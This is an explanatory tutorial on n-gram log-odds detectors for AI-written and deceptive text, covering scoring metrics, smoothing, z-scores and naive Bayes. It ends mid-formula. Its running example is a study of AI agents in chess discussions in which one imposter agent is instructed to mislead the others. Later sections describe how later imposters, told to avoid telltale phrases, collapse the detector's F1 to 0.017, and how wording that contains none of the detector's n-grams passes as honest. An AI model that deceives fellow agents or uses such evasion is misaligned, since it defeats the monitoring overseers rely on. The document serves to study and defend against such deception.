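# Detecting AI-generated and deceptive text with n-gram log-odds, and why such detectors fail when the text changes

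## What is an n-gram detector, and how is it scored?

An n-gram detector is a program that sorts texts into two classes by counting short word sequences. It compares texts whose class is already known, such as essays by people and essays by language models, to find which sequences appear more often in one class than in the other. It then assigns each new text to the class with the more similar phrasing. The method takes little computation, and anyone can check which phrases led to a classification. Researchers have applied it to historical essays of disputed authorship, junk mail and AI-written text, and more recently to messages in which one AI agent tries to mislead others.

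An n-gram detector's results can vary greatly with the text it is tested on. Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters*, trained one to pick out deceptive messages in discussions among AI agents playing chess. On a scale called F1, where 1 is perfect, it scored at least 0.968 when the test messages came from the same generation of deceptive strategies as the training messages. When it was trained on the second generation and tested on the fourth, it scored 0.017. In each turn of these games, four agents each analysed a possible move, read one another's analyses and then recommended a move. In many of the games one of the four had instructions to mislead the others, and the researchers changed those instructions over four generations.

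### From a sentence to features

An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words. A single word is a unigram, a pair is a bigram and a run of three is a trigram. For example, the sentence "I now recommend the quiet knight move" has seven words and therefore six bigrams: "I now", "now recommend", "recommend the", "the quiet", "quiet knight" and "knight move". A list of bigram counts preserves the word order within each pair but not the rest of the sentence's structure.

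A corpus is a collection of texts gathered for study, and a feature is any measurable property of a text that helps to sort it. In an n-gram detector, each distinct n-gram is a feature, and its value is a count or weighted count. A class label is a text's category, such as "deceptive" or "honest". A classifier takes a text's features and returns a label, using a rule it learns from examples that already have correct labels. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) call these correct labels gold labels in their textbook chapter *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*. People usually assign them by reading the texts, but the researchers in the chess experiment didn't need to, because they knew which agent they had told to deceive.

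Longer sequences identify a writer's phrasing more precisely than two or three words do, but they rarely recur. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) point out in *N-gram Language Models*, another chapter of the textbook, that even the entire web is too small to give good counts for whole sentences. Bigrams are already sparse. In their example, 9,332 sentences that people addressed to a restaurant-guide program have a vocabulary of 1,446 words, which allows about two million different bigrams. "I want" occurs 827 times, while most pairings of even a few related words like "eat", "lunch" and "spend" never occur. A detector trained on a modest corpus therefore relies on a small fraction of the phrases that a writer could have used.

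### AI-written, manipulative, deceptive

A classifier learns whatever distinction its labels mark, so the meaning of the labels matters. Three labels are easy to confuse.

A text is AI-written if a language model produced it. That is a fact about origin and says nothing about purpose: a model's accurate summary of a weather forecast is AI-written and perfectly innocent. Manipulative text is meant to steer the reader improperly, by exploiting fear, guilt or haste, say. A fundraising letter can do this with true statements only, if a person writes it to catch a widow in the first week of grief. Deceptive text is meant to create a false belief. Someone who dislikes a scarf and writes to the giver that it is lovely is deceiving, though hardly steering anyone anywhere. (Some people would count every lie as manipulation, but the cases come apart often enough to need two words.)

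A false text isn't necessarily deceptive either. A weak chess player who sincerely recommends a bad move is wrong but not deceptive. Le Mercier and colleagues included an honest but weak agent like this in some of their games to separate the effect of error from the effect of deceit. A message can also deceive even if every sentence in it is true, when the writer has chosen the sentences to mislead.

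A language model wrote all the chess messages, but only those from the imposter, the one agent instructed to mislead the group, are deceptive. A perfect detector of AI-written text would flag every agent, so it couldn't identify the imposter. Even a high score on the deceptive label doesn't show that a program can detect deceit itself. It shows only that the deceptive messages are worded differently from the rest.

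### Where the method came from

In 1787 and 1788 Alexander Hamilton, John Jay and James Madison published the *Federalist* papers anonymously to persuade New York to ratify the US Constitution. Historians later disagreed over whether Hamilton or Madison had written twelve of them. The two men's styles are hard to tell apart, and even their average sentence lengths are nearly the same, at 34.55 and 34.59 words. But Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, found that Hamilton used "upon" about three times per thousand words and Madison about once in six thousand. They combined many small differences in word rates like this one and attributed all twelve papers to Madison. They preferred filler words like "upon", "by" and "to" because a writer uses these at a fairly steady rate whatever the subject. They called a word like "war" "dangerous for discrimination" because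 its rate depends on the topic. A classifier that relied on "war" might only separate essays about armies from essays about voting, yet appear to recognise authors if each author in the test wrote about a different one of those topics.

Spam filters use the same idea. In *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998) represented each message by the words in it and used sorted mail to estimate how probable each word was in junk and in legitimate messages. Using words alone, their filter caught 94.3% of the junk, and 97.1% of the messages it marked as junk were junk. In *A Plan for Spam*, the programmer Paul Graham (2002) described a filter built from about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones. It scored single words, but Graham expected word pairs to distinguish spam better. In his mail, "offers" had a spam probability of 0.96. He estimated that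 "special offers" would have a probability of 0.99 and "approach offers", as in "this approach offers", 0.1 or less.

Both spam papers also contain early signs that such filters can fail. When Sahami and colleagues ran a fuller version of their filter on one user's incoming mail, one of its three false alarms was a junk message that somebody had forwarded with the words "Check out this spam...". It still had the wording of junk, although the person forwarding it wasn't sending it as junk. Graham warned that "spam evolves" and hoped that filters would keep up by learning from new spam.

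Detectors of machine text came next. *Generative AI Detection Using Simple Feature Selection and SVM* (Larson, 2025) reports that in 2019 Solaiman and colleagues had some success telling human web pages from the output of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They used unigrams and bigrams weighted by TF-IDF, which gives more weight to n-grams frequent in one text and less to those found in most texts. Machine text was easiest to catch when the model was restricted to its most probable next words, because it then overused common words. Larson's own detector used 40 unigrams and bigrams, nearly all of them filler words like "the", "of" and "in the", plus 15 punctuation patterns. Most later work used neural networks trained on pairs of human and machine texts, according to the survey of earlier research in *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026). The n-gram detector has stayed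 in use as a baseline that takes little compute.

### Counting catches and false alarms

Suppose a detector checks 400 messages, of which 100 are deceptive and 300 are honest, the mix one gets from groups of four agents with one imposter each. The results fit in a small table called a confusion matrix.

| | Flagged as deceptive | Passed as honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive messages | 90 | 10 | 100 |
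| Honest messages | 3 | 297 | 300 |
| Total | 93 | 307 | 400 |

Precision is the share of flagged messages that are deceptive (90 of 93, or 0.968). Recall is the share of deceptive messages that the detector flagged (90 of 100, or 0.90). The false positive rate is the share of honest messages that it flagged (3 of 300, or 0.01). The base rate is the share of all messages that are deceptive (100 of 400, or 0.25).

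F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.968 × 0.90 / 1.868 = 0.933

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two. If there are 100 messages to find and a detector flags only one of them and nothing else, its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.01. The ordinary average would be 0.505, but F1 is about 0.02.

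The F1 of 0.017 means that nearly all the deceptive messages passed as honest. In a set of 400 messages with this mix, a detector with that score could catch at most three of the 100 deceptive ones, however many false alarms it raised. Flagging every message would do much better, with a precision of 0.25, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.40.

F1 also depends on which class it is computed for. A detector that flags nothing has an F1 of 0 for the deceptive messages but 0.857 for the honest ones, because it labels all 300 messages honest and most of them are. Le Mercier and colleagues report F1 for the imposter's messages, which is more useful and harder to score well on.

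Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, has a similar weakness. Jurafsky and Martin imagine a pie company looking for the 100 tweets in a million that mention its pies. A program that labels every tweet "not about pie" is 99.99% accurate and finds none of the 100.

Precision and F1 also depend on the base rate. If the detector in the table keeps its recall of 0.90 and its false positive rate of 0.01, but only 100 of 10,000 messages are deceptive, it catches 90 of them and also flags 99 of the 9,900 honest messages. Precision drops from 0.968 to 0.476 and F1 from 0.933 to 0.623, even though the detector hasn't changed. Precision or F1 measured on a balanced test set is therefore a poor guide to performance where deception is rare, unless the false positive rate is reported too. Larson reports both F1 and the false positive rate. On the final test, his detector had a seemingly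 serviceable F1 of 0.829, but its false positive rate was 0.330, meaning it labeled a third of the human texts as machine-generated.

All these figures depend on a threshold. Most classifiers give each text a score, and the threshold is how high that score must be for the text to be flagged. A stricter threshold generally produces fewer false alarms but more misses. Sahami and colleagues required a probability above 99.9% before their filter classified a message as junk, because losing a real message is worse than seeing an advertisement.

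AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures a detector's performance without requiring a threshold. It is the probability that the detector gives a random deceptive text a higher score than a random honest one. If two deceptive messages score 0.9 and 0.4 and two honest ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the deceptive message ranks higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1. AUROC does not depend on the base rate, but it can remain high even when the detector catches nothing, because every score can fall below the threshold in use without changing the order.

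### Testing on the same kind of text, and on a later kind

A good score on the training texts proves little, because a detector can get one by memorising them. Researchers therefore hold some texts back from training and test the detector on those. How much that score proves depends on where the held-back texts came from.

In an in-distribution test, the held-back texts are new but come from the same process as the training texts, with the same authors or models, the same instructions and the same kind of subject. Randomly splitting one collection of texts in two produces such a test. Mosteller and Wallace did something similar when they chose and weighted their words on about half of the papers of known authorship and tested the result on the other half. They expected somewhat worse results on the second half, because words chosen for working well on one half rarely work quite as well on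 the other. They also warned of an "additional slump" when new texts are unlike those used for the weighting.

A cross-generation test checks for that drop by training a detector on texts from one generation and testing it on texts from a later one. The generations can be successive language models or, as in the chess experiment, successive sets of deceptive strategies. Baidya and colleagues use a related design that does not depend on time. They train on each of two collections, one of human and ChatGPT answers and one of human answers and answers by another language model, Mistral-7B, and test on both. Two of the four scores are in-distribution, and the other two measure how well the detector works when the language model and the mix of subjects change together.

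A word-count detector can still work on texts newer than its training data. The junk-mail figures of 97.1% and 94.3% came from messages that arrived after all the training mail. But the senders had no particular reason to evade a filter that was still an experiment.

Jurafsky and Martin advise that a test set should reflect the language for which the system is intended, so anyone building a speech recogniser for chemistry lectures should test it on chemistry lectures. For a deception detector, that language includes whatever deceivers write once they have an incentive to avoid detection. Graham thought that anyone with a plan for stopping spam had to say how well it would hold up if the spammers knew exactly how it worked. The 0.968 comes from an in-distribution test, which does not measure how well a detector holds up against people trying to evade it. The 0.017 comes from a test in which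 the later imposters were instructed to avoid the phrases that had given earlier ones away.

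## How is a phrase given a log-odds score?

Telling an imposter which phrases to avoid requires a list of the phrases that give imposters away. Le Mercier and colleagues looked for these phrases with the odds ratio, which compares how often a phrase occurs in two classes of text. The odds ratio is easy to calculate, but its simplest form puts some very strange phrases at the top of the list. In *Fightin' Words*, Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) tested a series of measures on the same set of speeches to find out why. Researchers who compare human and AI text still use the version they arrived at.

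The speeches were all about abortion and were given in the US Senate in 1999 and 2000. The two classes were Democrats and Republicans. Most readers know roughly how the parties differ on abortion, so they can quickly judge whether a word list makes sense. Monroe and colleagues counted word stems, so their lists contain items like "babi", for "baby" and "babies". The same formulas work for bigrams or any other n-gram.

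A phrase's log-odds score depends on four counts. The phrase occurs a times in class A and b times in class B. Counting repeats, class A contains n_A n-grams in total and class B contains n_B.

### From differences to ratios

The crudest measure is a − b, and it mostly registers who talked more. In the abortion speeches it makes "the", "of" and "and" Republican words. Dividing by the totals removes that problem:

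difference of proportions = a/n_A − b/n_B

Some real differences now appear, with Republicans talking more about babies and Democrats more about women. But "to" is still the most Democratic word and "the" the most Republican. The count of a word that occurs thousands of times can easily differ by dozens between two samples by chance, and that difference may exceed the total count of a more informative word.

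Monroe and colleagues think such filler words (usually called stop words) cause trouble because they are frequent, whatever their grammatical role, so the common remedy of deleting them before counting addresses the wrong cause. It would remove "her", which has obvious political content in a debate on abortion, but keep "Senate", which counts as a Democratic word on this measure only because senators say it so often.

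Ratios avoid the bias towards common words. The odds of a phrase are its count divided by the count of everything else in the class:

odds in A = a/(n_A − a)

odds ratio = [a/(n_A − a)] / [b/(n_B − b)]

For any single phrase, the odds are nearly the same as the proportion, because one phrase makes up so little of the text. An odds ratio of 5 therefore means that the phrase is about five times as frequent in A. In the Senate speeches, the odds of "babi" are 5.4 times as high for Republicans as for Democrats, and the odds of "April" are 7.4 times as high, but only the difference in "babi" is informative.

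Odds ratios are also lopsided. Phrases that favour A can score anything from 1 to infinity, while those that favour B are squeezed between 0 and 1. Taking the logarithm fixes this:

log-odds ratio = log[a/(n_A − a)] − log[b/(n_B − b)]

If the logarithm is base 2, the score rises by 1 each time the odds ratio doubles. A phrase scores 3 if its odds are eight times as high in A as in B, −3 if they are eight times as high in B as in A, and 0 if they are equal.

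If a phrase never occurs in one of the classes, its score is infinite. Ranking phrases by these scores fills the top of the list with such phrases. The most Democratic stems become "bankruptci", "Snow[e]" (a senator's name), "ratifi", "confidenti" and "church", and the most Republican ones "infant", "admit", "Chines", "industri" and "40". Monroe and colleagues also tried removing every word with a zero count, which put "treati" and "perfect" at the two ends of the list.

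Some researchers still discard words that never occur in one of the two sets of texts. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) compares human-written abstracts of scientific papers with AI-rewritten versions, and its main word list includes only words that occur at least five times in both. This threshold keeps the scores finite and fairly stable, but it also excludes any word that only the AI used, however often, even though such a word could be the best marker.

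The usual alternative is to add a small number, often 0.5, to the counts. This makes the scores finite, but obscure words still rank highest. "Bankruptci" is connected to abortion because Senator Charles Schumer had proposed an amendment to stop clinic protesters from escaping fines by declaring bankruptcy, but it isn't the word that best sums up the Democratic position. Mildenberger (2023) explains in *Assessing keyness using permutation tests* that a bare ratio doesn't account for random variation in sampling, so very rare words get very high scores that may be due to chance.

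Requiring a minimum count doesn't help much either. Monroe and colleagues point to a list in the book *Freakonomics* of the baby names that best signal highly educated parents, which for girls starts with Lucienne and Marie-Claire. Only names that occurred at least ten times were eligible. They suspect that most of the names on the list occurred ten times or barely more, because chance shifts the averages of the rarest eligible names most.

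### Smoothing, variance and the z-score

What the ratio lacks is a measure of how much evidence stands behind it. To supply one, Monroe and colleagues start from a simple model of how the text arises. Each class has a fixed probability for every phrase, and its text is a long series of independent draws from those probabilities. Before looking at the counts, the analyst also states a prior, meaning a provisional belief about what the probabilities are. They use a Dirichlet prior, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1. Its great convenience is that in the final formula it amounts to adding imaginary occurrences, or pseudo-counts, to the real ones:

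δ = log[(a + α)/(n_A + α₀ − a − α)] − log[(b + α)/(n_B + α₀ − b − α)]

Here δ is the smoothed log-odds ratio, α is the pseudo-count for this phrase and α₀ is the sum of the pseudo-counts for all phrases. Adding "a little bit to the zeroes" therefore amounts to using a Dirichlet prior. Kessler warns in *Classy words*, a worked notebook on these measures, that programmers often forget to include α₀. When they do, the estimated probabilities add up to more than 1.

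The same model gives an approximate variance for δ, which measures how far it would move if one could draw the texts again:

σ² ≈ 1/(a + α) + 1/(b + α)

(The full expression has two more terms, one for all the other phrases in each class, but they are tiny.) The smaller of the two counts dominates this sum, so a phrase that is rare in either class has an uncertain score. Dividing by the square root of the variance gives the z-score:

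z = δ/σ

If a phrase is equally probable in both classes and the model's assumptions hold, z falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 about one time in twenty, which is why 1.96 is a common cut-off.

To see the difference this makes, suppose the deceptive messages and the honest messages contain 100,000 bigrams each. The first bigram occurs 80 times in the deceptive messages and twice in the honest ones. The second occurs four times in the deceptive messages and never in the honest ones. For each of these two bigrams, we add 0.5 to its count in each class and 0.5 to the combined count of all other bigrams in that class, so α₀ is 1.

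For the first bigram, the odds ratio is (80.5/99,920.5) / (2.5/99,998.5), or 32.2. Its logarithm is 5.0 in base 2 and 3.47 in base e. The variance is 1/80.5 + 1/2.5 = 0.412. Its square root is 0.642, so z is 3.47/0.642, or 5.4.

For the second phrase, the odds ratio is (4.5/99,996.5) / (0.5/100,000.5), or 9.0. Its logarithm is 3.2 in base 2 and 2.20 in base e. The variance is 1/4.5 + 1/0.5 = 2.222, so the standard error is 1.491 and z is 2.20/1.491, or 1.5.

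Both bigrams pass a cut-off of 3 on the base-2 scale, which is an eightfold difference in odds, but only the first passes a cut-off of 1.96 on z. Le Mercier and colleagues used the base-2 cut-off of 3 to count 6,215 extreme n-grams in the messages of second-generation imposters. With these class sizes and this smoothing, four occurrences in one class and none in the other are enough to pass the base-2 cut-off, while the z cut-off requires nine and none.

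The variance formula assumes natural logarithms. Dividing the second bigram's base-2 score by 1.491 therefore gives a value that is too high, 2.1, and the bigram passes when it should fail.

A phrase can also have a high z when its frequency hardly differs between the classes. A third bigram, as ordinary as "of the", might occur 1,200 times in one class and 1,000 times in the other. Its z is 4.3, well above the cut-off, but its odds are only about 20% higher in the first class (0.27 on the base-2 scale). The log-odds ratio measures the size of a difference, while z measures the strength of the evidence that there is one. Someone who uses "marker" to mean a phrase *much* more frequent in one class therefore has reason to require both a high log-odds ratio and a high z.

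Ranking the words in the Senate speeches by z produces the first list that a reader would recognise as the abortion debate. The Republican words concern the baby and the details of the procedure known as partial-birth abortion, while the Democratic words concern women and their right to choose. But "the", "of", "be", "not" and "my" still rank too high, though they have little to do with party. Like the third bigram, they occur so often that even a slight difference in usage produces a large z.

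### Choosing the prior

The size of the pseudo-count can change which phrases rank highest. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports two studies in which people wrote narratives with AI suggestions. It compares the unigrams and bigrams in the writers' own wording with those in the suggestions they accepted, using a pseudo-count of 0.001 for every token. Here is how lowering the pseudo-count from 0.5 to 0.001 affects the two invented bigrams above and a third that occurs 80 times in the deceptive messages and never in the honest ones.

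| Deceptive and honest counts | Base-2 score, α = 0.5 | z, α = 0.5 | Base-2 score, α = 0.001 | z, α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 and 2 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| 4 and 0 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 12.0 | 0.3 |
| 80 and 0 | 7.3 | 3.6 | 16.3 | 0.4 |

With the smaller pseudo-count, the log-odds ratio of the second bigram rises to 12.0, far above that of the first, which has much more evidence behind it. Ranking by z removes the second bigram again, but it also removes the 80-to-0 bigram, the most convincing marker of the three. This happens because the approximate variance includes the term 1/(b + α), which is 1,000 when b is 0 and α is 0.001. Monroe and colleagues derived that variance by assuming that real counts are much larger than pseudo-counts, which is false when a count is zero. Even with a pseudo-count of 0.5, the bigram that never occurs in honest text gets a lower z than the one that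 occurs there twice. An analyst who ranks by z alone should therefore look separately at phrases that occur in only one class.

A pseudo-count that is the same for every phrase is called an uninformative prior. It treats "the" and "nuclear" as equally likely before the counting starts, which nobody believes. An informative prior gives each phrase a pseudo-count in proportion to its frequency in a background corpus:

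α = α₀ × (count of the phrase in the background corpus / total count in the background corpus)

For the abortion speeches, Monroe and colleagues took the background frequencies from Senate speech on many topics. They set α₀ to the equivalent of 500 words per party per day, about what each party typically said on a topic. With these settings, "the", "you", "not", "of" and "be" dropped out of the Republican top 20, and "aliv", "infant", "brutal", "brain" and "necessari" entered it.

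For the invented bigrams, let α₀ be 100,000, as large as each class. If the ordinary bigram makes up 1% of the background corpus, it receives 1,000 pseudo-counts in each class, and its z falls from 4.3 to 3.1. If the 80-to-2 bigram makes up 0.01%, it receives ten in each class. Its log-odds ratio shrinks from 5.0 to 2.9, but its z *rises* from 5.4 to 6.6, because the extra ten reduce the uncertainty from the small honest count. The prior therefore widens the gap between the two z-scores. A cut-off chosen under one prior also can't simply be reused under another. With this prior, the 80-to-2 bigram, the best marker in the example, fails the test of an eightfold difference.

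Researchers disagree about how large α₀ should be. Kessler compared three ways of setting it, using about 4,900 positive and negative film reviews, with plot summaries as the background corpus. In Kessler's experience, the most useful setting makes the prior ten times the size of each class. A stronger prior lets "winning", an infrequent word that occurs only in the positive reviews, rank above more common words associated with praise. Kessler reads Monroe and colleagues as scaling the prior to the average document length, which pushes "fun" and "entertaining" below the cut-off. The third option is to use the raw background counts.

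The choice of background corpus also matters. Kessler notes that frequency lists for n-grams of two or more words are large and unwieldy, and that lists for politics and technology quickly go out of date. Language-model researchers can at least use the right kind of text. For example, *Artificial Impressions* (2025), which examines how the content and style of prompts affect models' responses, uses 10,000 randomly chosen prompts from a collection of real chats as its background.

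With any Dirichlet prior, every phrase ends up with some nonzero score, and the analyst still has to decide where the list of markers stops. Monroe and colleagues offer a different prior for this purpose. It applies to β, the logarithm of a phrase's probability in one class relative to that of a fixed reference phrase:

p(β) = (γ/2) × exp(−γ|β − β̂|)

In this formula, β̂ is the value estimated from both classes together, and γ sets the strength of the prior. The formula describes a Laplace distribution, whose sharp peak at β̂ makes the best estimate for most phrases exactly β̂ in both classes. The difference between the two estimates is then exactly zero, and only phrases with strong evidence get a nonzero difference. On the topic of abortion, the chart of scores is nearly blank, and a few stems dominate what remains, including "kill", "babi" and "procedur" for Republicans and "women", "decis"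 and "right" for Democrats.

Monroe and colleagues then ran the Laplace version on speeches congratulating home-state sports teams, where there should be no party difference. It found almost none, with "football" very slightly Republican and "great" and "women" slightly Democratic. Anyone who makes a list of markers could run a similar check. However, the Laplace prior has no simple formula for the answer and takes much more computation. Monroe and colleagues recommend it for deciding which words to keep, and the informative Dirichlet prior for deciding how much each should count.

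They wanted to describe how the parties talk and didn't need to guess a senator's party, which is public knowledge. A detector has to guess which group a text came from, usually by adding up the weights of all its phrases. Even if the scores describe each group's language well, their sum may not give accurate guesses.

### What a high score can't settle

All of these z-scores rest on the assumption that each phrase is an independent draw. Real texts don't behave like that, since a writer who has used an unusual phrase once is quite likely to use it again. Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues (2016), in *Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora*, give a memorable example from 409 works of British fiction. The name "Matilda" occurs 408 times in the books by men and 169 times in the books by women, although the women's books contain more words overall. By the formula above, z is about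 11. But all 408 of the men's occurrences are in a single book. Three tests that take account of how a word is spread over the texts, and a fourth that uses the gaps between its occurrences, find nothing remarkable, with p-values from 0.19 to 0.78. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if chance alone is at work.)

The problem extends beyond proper names. Lijffijt and colleagues took the opening 2,000 words of each book and repeatedly assigned 200 books at random to one group and 200 to another, so any difference between the groups was due to chance. A sound test should then give a p-value below 0.05 in 5% of the splits, below 0.01 in 1%, and so on. The chi-squared test, which treats every word as independent, clearly departed from that pattern for 57.6% of the 3,302 words they checked, including some very common and evenly spread ones. Monroe and colleagues remark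 that a chi-squared test selects nearly the same words as z does, so the result casts doubt on z as well.

The tests that Lijffijt and colleagues recommend compare one frequency per text. For example, a Wilcoxon rank-sum test ranks all the texts by how often they use a word and checks whether one class has more of the high ranks than chance would likely produce. These tests gave wrong results for under 5% of the words, all of them infrequent and unevenly spread. A deception detector should therefore count how many messages, and preferably how many separate runs or agents, contain a phrase, because 80 occurrences spread over 80 messages are much better evidence than 80 in one long transcript.

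Testing many bigrams also lets some pass by chance. If 10,000 bigrams are frequent enough to test and none of them truly differs between the classes, about 500 will still pass a cut-off of 1.96. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the accepted error rate by the number of tests. For 10,000 bigrams and an overall rate of 5%, it raises the cut-off to about 4.6. The 80-to-2 bigram still passes with its score of 5.4. "Matilda" would also pass with its 11, because a stricter cut-off doesn't correct an underestimated variance.

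Another defence is to compute z separately on two datasets and rank each word by the lower of its two scores, as *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) does with two benchmarks for AI agents. A word that scores high on one benchmark by chance, or because of that benchmark's subject matter, will rarely score high on both.

The more serious worry is that a word's score can reflect subject matter, which is why Mosteller and Wallace distrusted the word "war". *Lexicons for Sentiment, Affect, and Connotation*, another chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, reports the words that z with an informative prior picks out of 900,000 restaurant reviews. The words for one-star reviews include "worst" and "rude", but those for five-star reviews include "chocolate", "wine" and "atmosphere". These indicate dessert and an expensive restaurant, and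 a reviewer who hated an expensive restaurant would use them too.

Two groups of texts can differ in their speakers as well as their subject. More of the Senate's women were Democrats than Republicans, so a word might score as Democratic partly because of the speaker's sex. Monroe and colleagues therefore compared women and men within the Democratic party, and found that the clearest difference was whether they called the adult in an abortion a woman or a mother. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* similarly computes separate log-odds ratios for each combination of country and scientific field, in addition to its pooled word list.

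A phrase in AI-written text may score high because of the prompt. If an experimenter instructs deceptive agents to praise a colleague before disagreeing, "excellent point" will get a high deception score, and an honest agent who says it to be polite will look deceptive. The selection of texts can also affect the scores. In *The As-If Machine*, the AI class contains only suggestions that participants accepted, so its markers reflect the participants' taste as well as the phrases the model tends to use.

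The sign of a score can change with circumstances. Monroe and colleagues tracked Senate speeches on judicial nominations from 1997 to 2004 and found that "vote" shifted from a Democratic word to a Republican one. Democrats had demanded votes on President Clinton's nominees while Republicans blocked them, and the parties switched roles under President Bush.

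## How do phrase weights become a verdict on a text?

To judge a whole message, a detector has to combine the evidence from all the phrases into one number. Naive Bayes, which dates from 1961, does this by adding up scores that are almost identical to log-odds ratios. Le Mercier and colleagues used logistic regression for their n-gram detector, which also adds up weights but finds them differently, and this matters when phrases overlap.

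### Naive Bayes

Counting phrases in labelled messages shows how probable certain words are if a message is deceptive. A detector needs the reverse, the probability that a message is deceptive given its words. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(deceptive | text) = P(text | deceptive) × P(deceptive) / P(text)

The same rule holds for "honest". Dividing one equation by the other removes P(text), which nobody could estimate anyway, and leaves the odds that the message is deceptive:

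P(deceptive | text) / P(honest | text) = [P(deceptive) / P(honest)] × [P(text | deceptive) / P(text | honest)]

The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, which depend only on the base rate. The second is the likelihood ratio, and it is a problem because almost every message is unique, so there are no counts for it. Naive Bayes gets around this with two assumptions, as Jurafsky and Martin explain. The bag-of-words assumption is that an n-gram means the same wherever it stands in the text. The independence assumption, the "naive" one, is that within each class the presence of one n-gram doesn't make any other more or less likely. The probability of the text is then the product of the probabilities of its n-grams, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

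log-odds of deceptive = ln[P(deceptive) / P(honest)] + sum over all n-grams g in the text of ln[P(g | deceptive) / P(g | honest)]

Each term in the sum is a log likelihood ratio, which compares an n-gram's share of the deceptive text with its share of the honest text. A log-odds ratio compares the odds instead, but the two are nearly equal for rare n-grams. For a bigram that makes up 1.2% of one class and 1% of the other, the log likelihood ratio is 0.182 and the log-odds ratio is 0.184, and the gap is smaller for rarer bigrams. A z-score can't replace either ratio in the sum, because it grows with the size of the corpus even if the difference between the classes stays the same.

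Jurafsky and Martin work through a small example with single words. The training set has three negative film reviews and two positive ones, and the new review reads "predictable with no fun". They add 1 to every word count because "fun" never occurs in the negative reviews, and a probability of zero would rule out that class regardless of the other words. In log-odds favouring "negative", the base rate contributes 0.41, "predictable" 0.53, "no" 0.53 and "fun" −0.85. The word "with" contributes nothing because it isn't in the training reviews. The total is 0.62, which corresponds to a probability of 0.65 that the review is negative.

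The verdict is right, but the detector counted "fun" as praise even though the reviewer complained of having no fun. A bigram detector could give "no fun" its own weight, but only if that pair appeared in its training data.

### One message, worked through

Suppose one agent in four is an imposter, and an agent in the chess discussion writes, "I was initially drawn to the rook move, but the knight deserves more consideration, so I now recommend it." Three of the bigrams have weights, and for now the others have a weight of zero. The weights are invented, but the phrases come from Le Mercier and colleagues, who later forbade imposters to use the first two and put "I now recommend" on a list of phrases to use instead.

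| Evidence | Contribution | Running total | Probability of deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate of one in four, ln(1/3) | −1.10 | −1.10 | 0.25 |
| "was initially" | +3.5 | 2.40 | 0.92 |
| "deserves more" | +2.1 | 4.50 | 0.99 |
| "now recommend" | −1.2 | 3.30 | 0.96 |

The last column comes from the sigmoid function, which converts any log-odds total s into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

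A total of 3.3 means odds of about 27 to 1, or a probability of 0.96.

The detector flags a message as deceptive when this probability exceeds a threshold, usually 0.5. That threshold corresponds to a total of zero, where the evidence for and against deception is balanced, including the base rate. A threshold of 0.9 corresponds to a total of 2.2, and the 0.999 that Sahami and colleagues required for junk mail corresponds to 6.9. The detector would flag the chess message at 0.9 but not at 0.999.

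The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If expelling an honest agent is nine times as bad as missing an imposter, flagging an agent is worthwhile only when the probability that it is an imposter is above 0.9. Some tests also allow a detector to abstain. In the 2025 PAN competition in detecting AI-written text, described in *LOG-AID* (Titze and Halvani, 2025), a score of exactly 0.5 counted as no answer.

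The base rate can also change the verdict. If only one message in 100 is deceptive, the first row of the table becomes ln(1/99), or −4.60. With the same words, the total is then −0.2 and the probability of deception is 0.45, so the detector classifies the message as honest.

In principle, a detector built for one base rate can be adapted to another by adding the new prior log-odds to every total and subtracting the old. Le Mercier and colleagues tried this on a neural detector after adjusting its final layer with ten deceptive and ten honest messages. On test sets with 75 honest messages for each deceptive one, the correction raised precision from 0.361 to 0.746 but cut recall from 0.693 to 0.300. It overshot because they used the even mix of those twenty messages as the old base rate, while earlier training had fitted the detector to five honest messages for each deceptive one. They advise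 setting the threshold for the base rate where the detector will be used, and point out that unlabelled honest messages are enough for this.

### Phrases the detector has never seen

An n-gram that never occurred in training has no weight, so it adds nothing to the total. Jurafsky and Martin recommend dropping such words from the text. Smoothing them like the rest would bias the total towards the class with less training text. If the honest training text were three times as long as the deceptive text, the same pseudo-count would be a larger share of the deceptive class, and every unknown n-gram would add as much as 1.1 (the natural logarithm of 3) towards deception.

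Because the detector drops unknown n-grams, a message made up entirely of them has a total equal to the prior, which is −1.10 in the chess example. That corresponds to a 0.25 probability of deception, so the message passes as honest at a threshold of 0.5. An imposter can therefore get past such a detector by using wording that contains none of its n-grams, even if the message doesn't sound especially honest.

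Even n-grams that occurred in training may lack a weight. The detector in the chess study has 5,000 weights. Its main training set contains 22,104 messages, and honest messages average about 110 words, so the set must contain far more than 5,000 different bigrams.

### Where independence fails

Neighbouring bigrams share a word, so they violate the independence assumption. In the chess message, "was initially" and "initially drawn" belong to one expression. If "initially drawn" also has a weight of +3.5, naive Bayes adds it in full. The total rises from 3.3 to 6.8 and the probability from 0.96 to 0.999, although the second bigram provides almost no new evidence. Naive Bayes probabilities are therefore often too extreme, and a long stock phrase can outweigh several separate pieces of evidence.

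Jurafsky and Martin describe a variant, binary naive Bayes, that partly corrects for repetition of the same word by counting each word at most once per text. This often improves the classification of reviews, but it does not correct for different n-grams that tend to occur together.

### Logistic regression on TF-IDF bigrams

Logistic regression keeps the sum and the sigmoid but drops the independence assumption. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, write the total as

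s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

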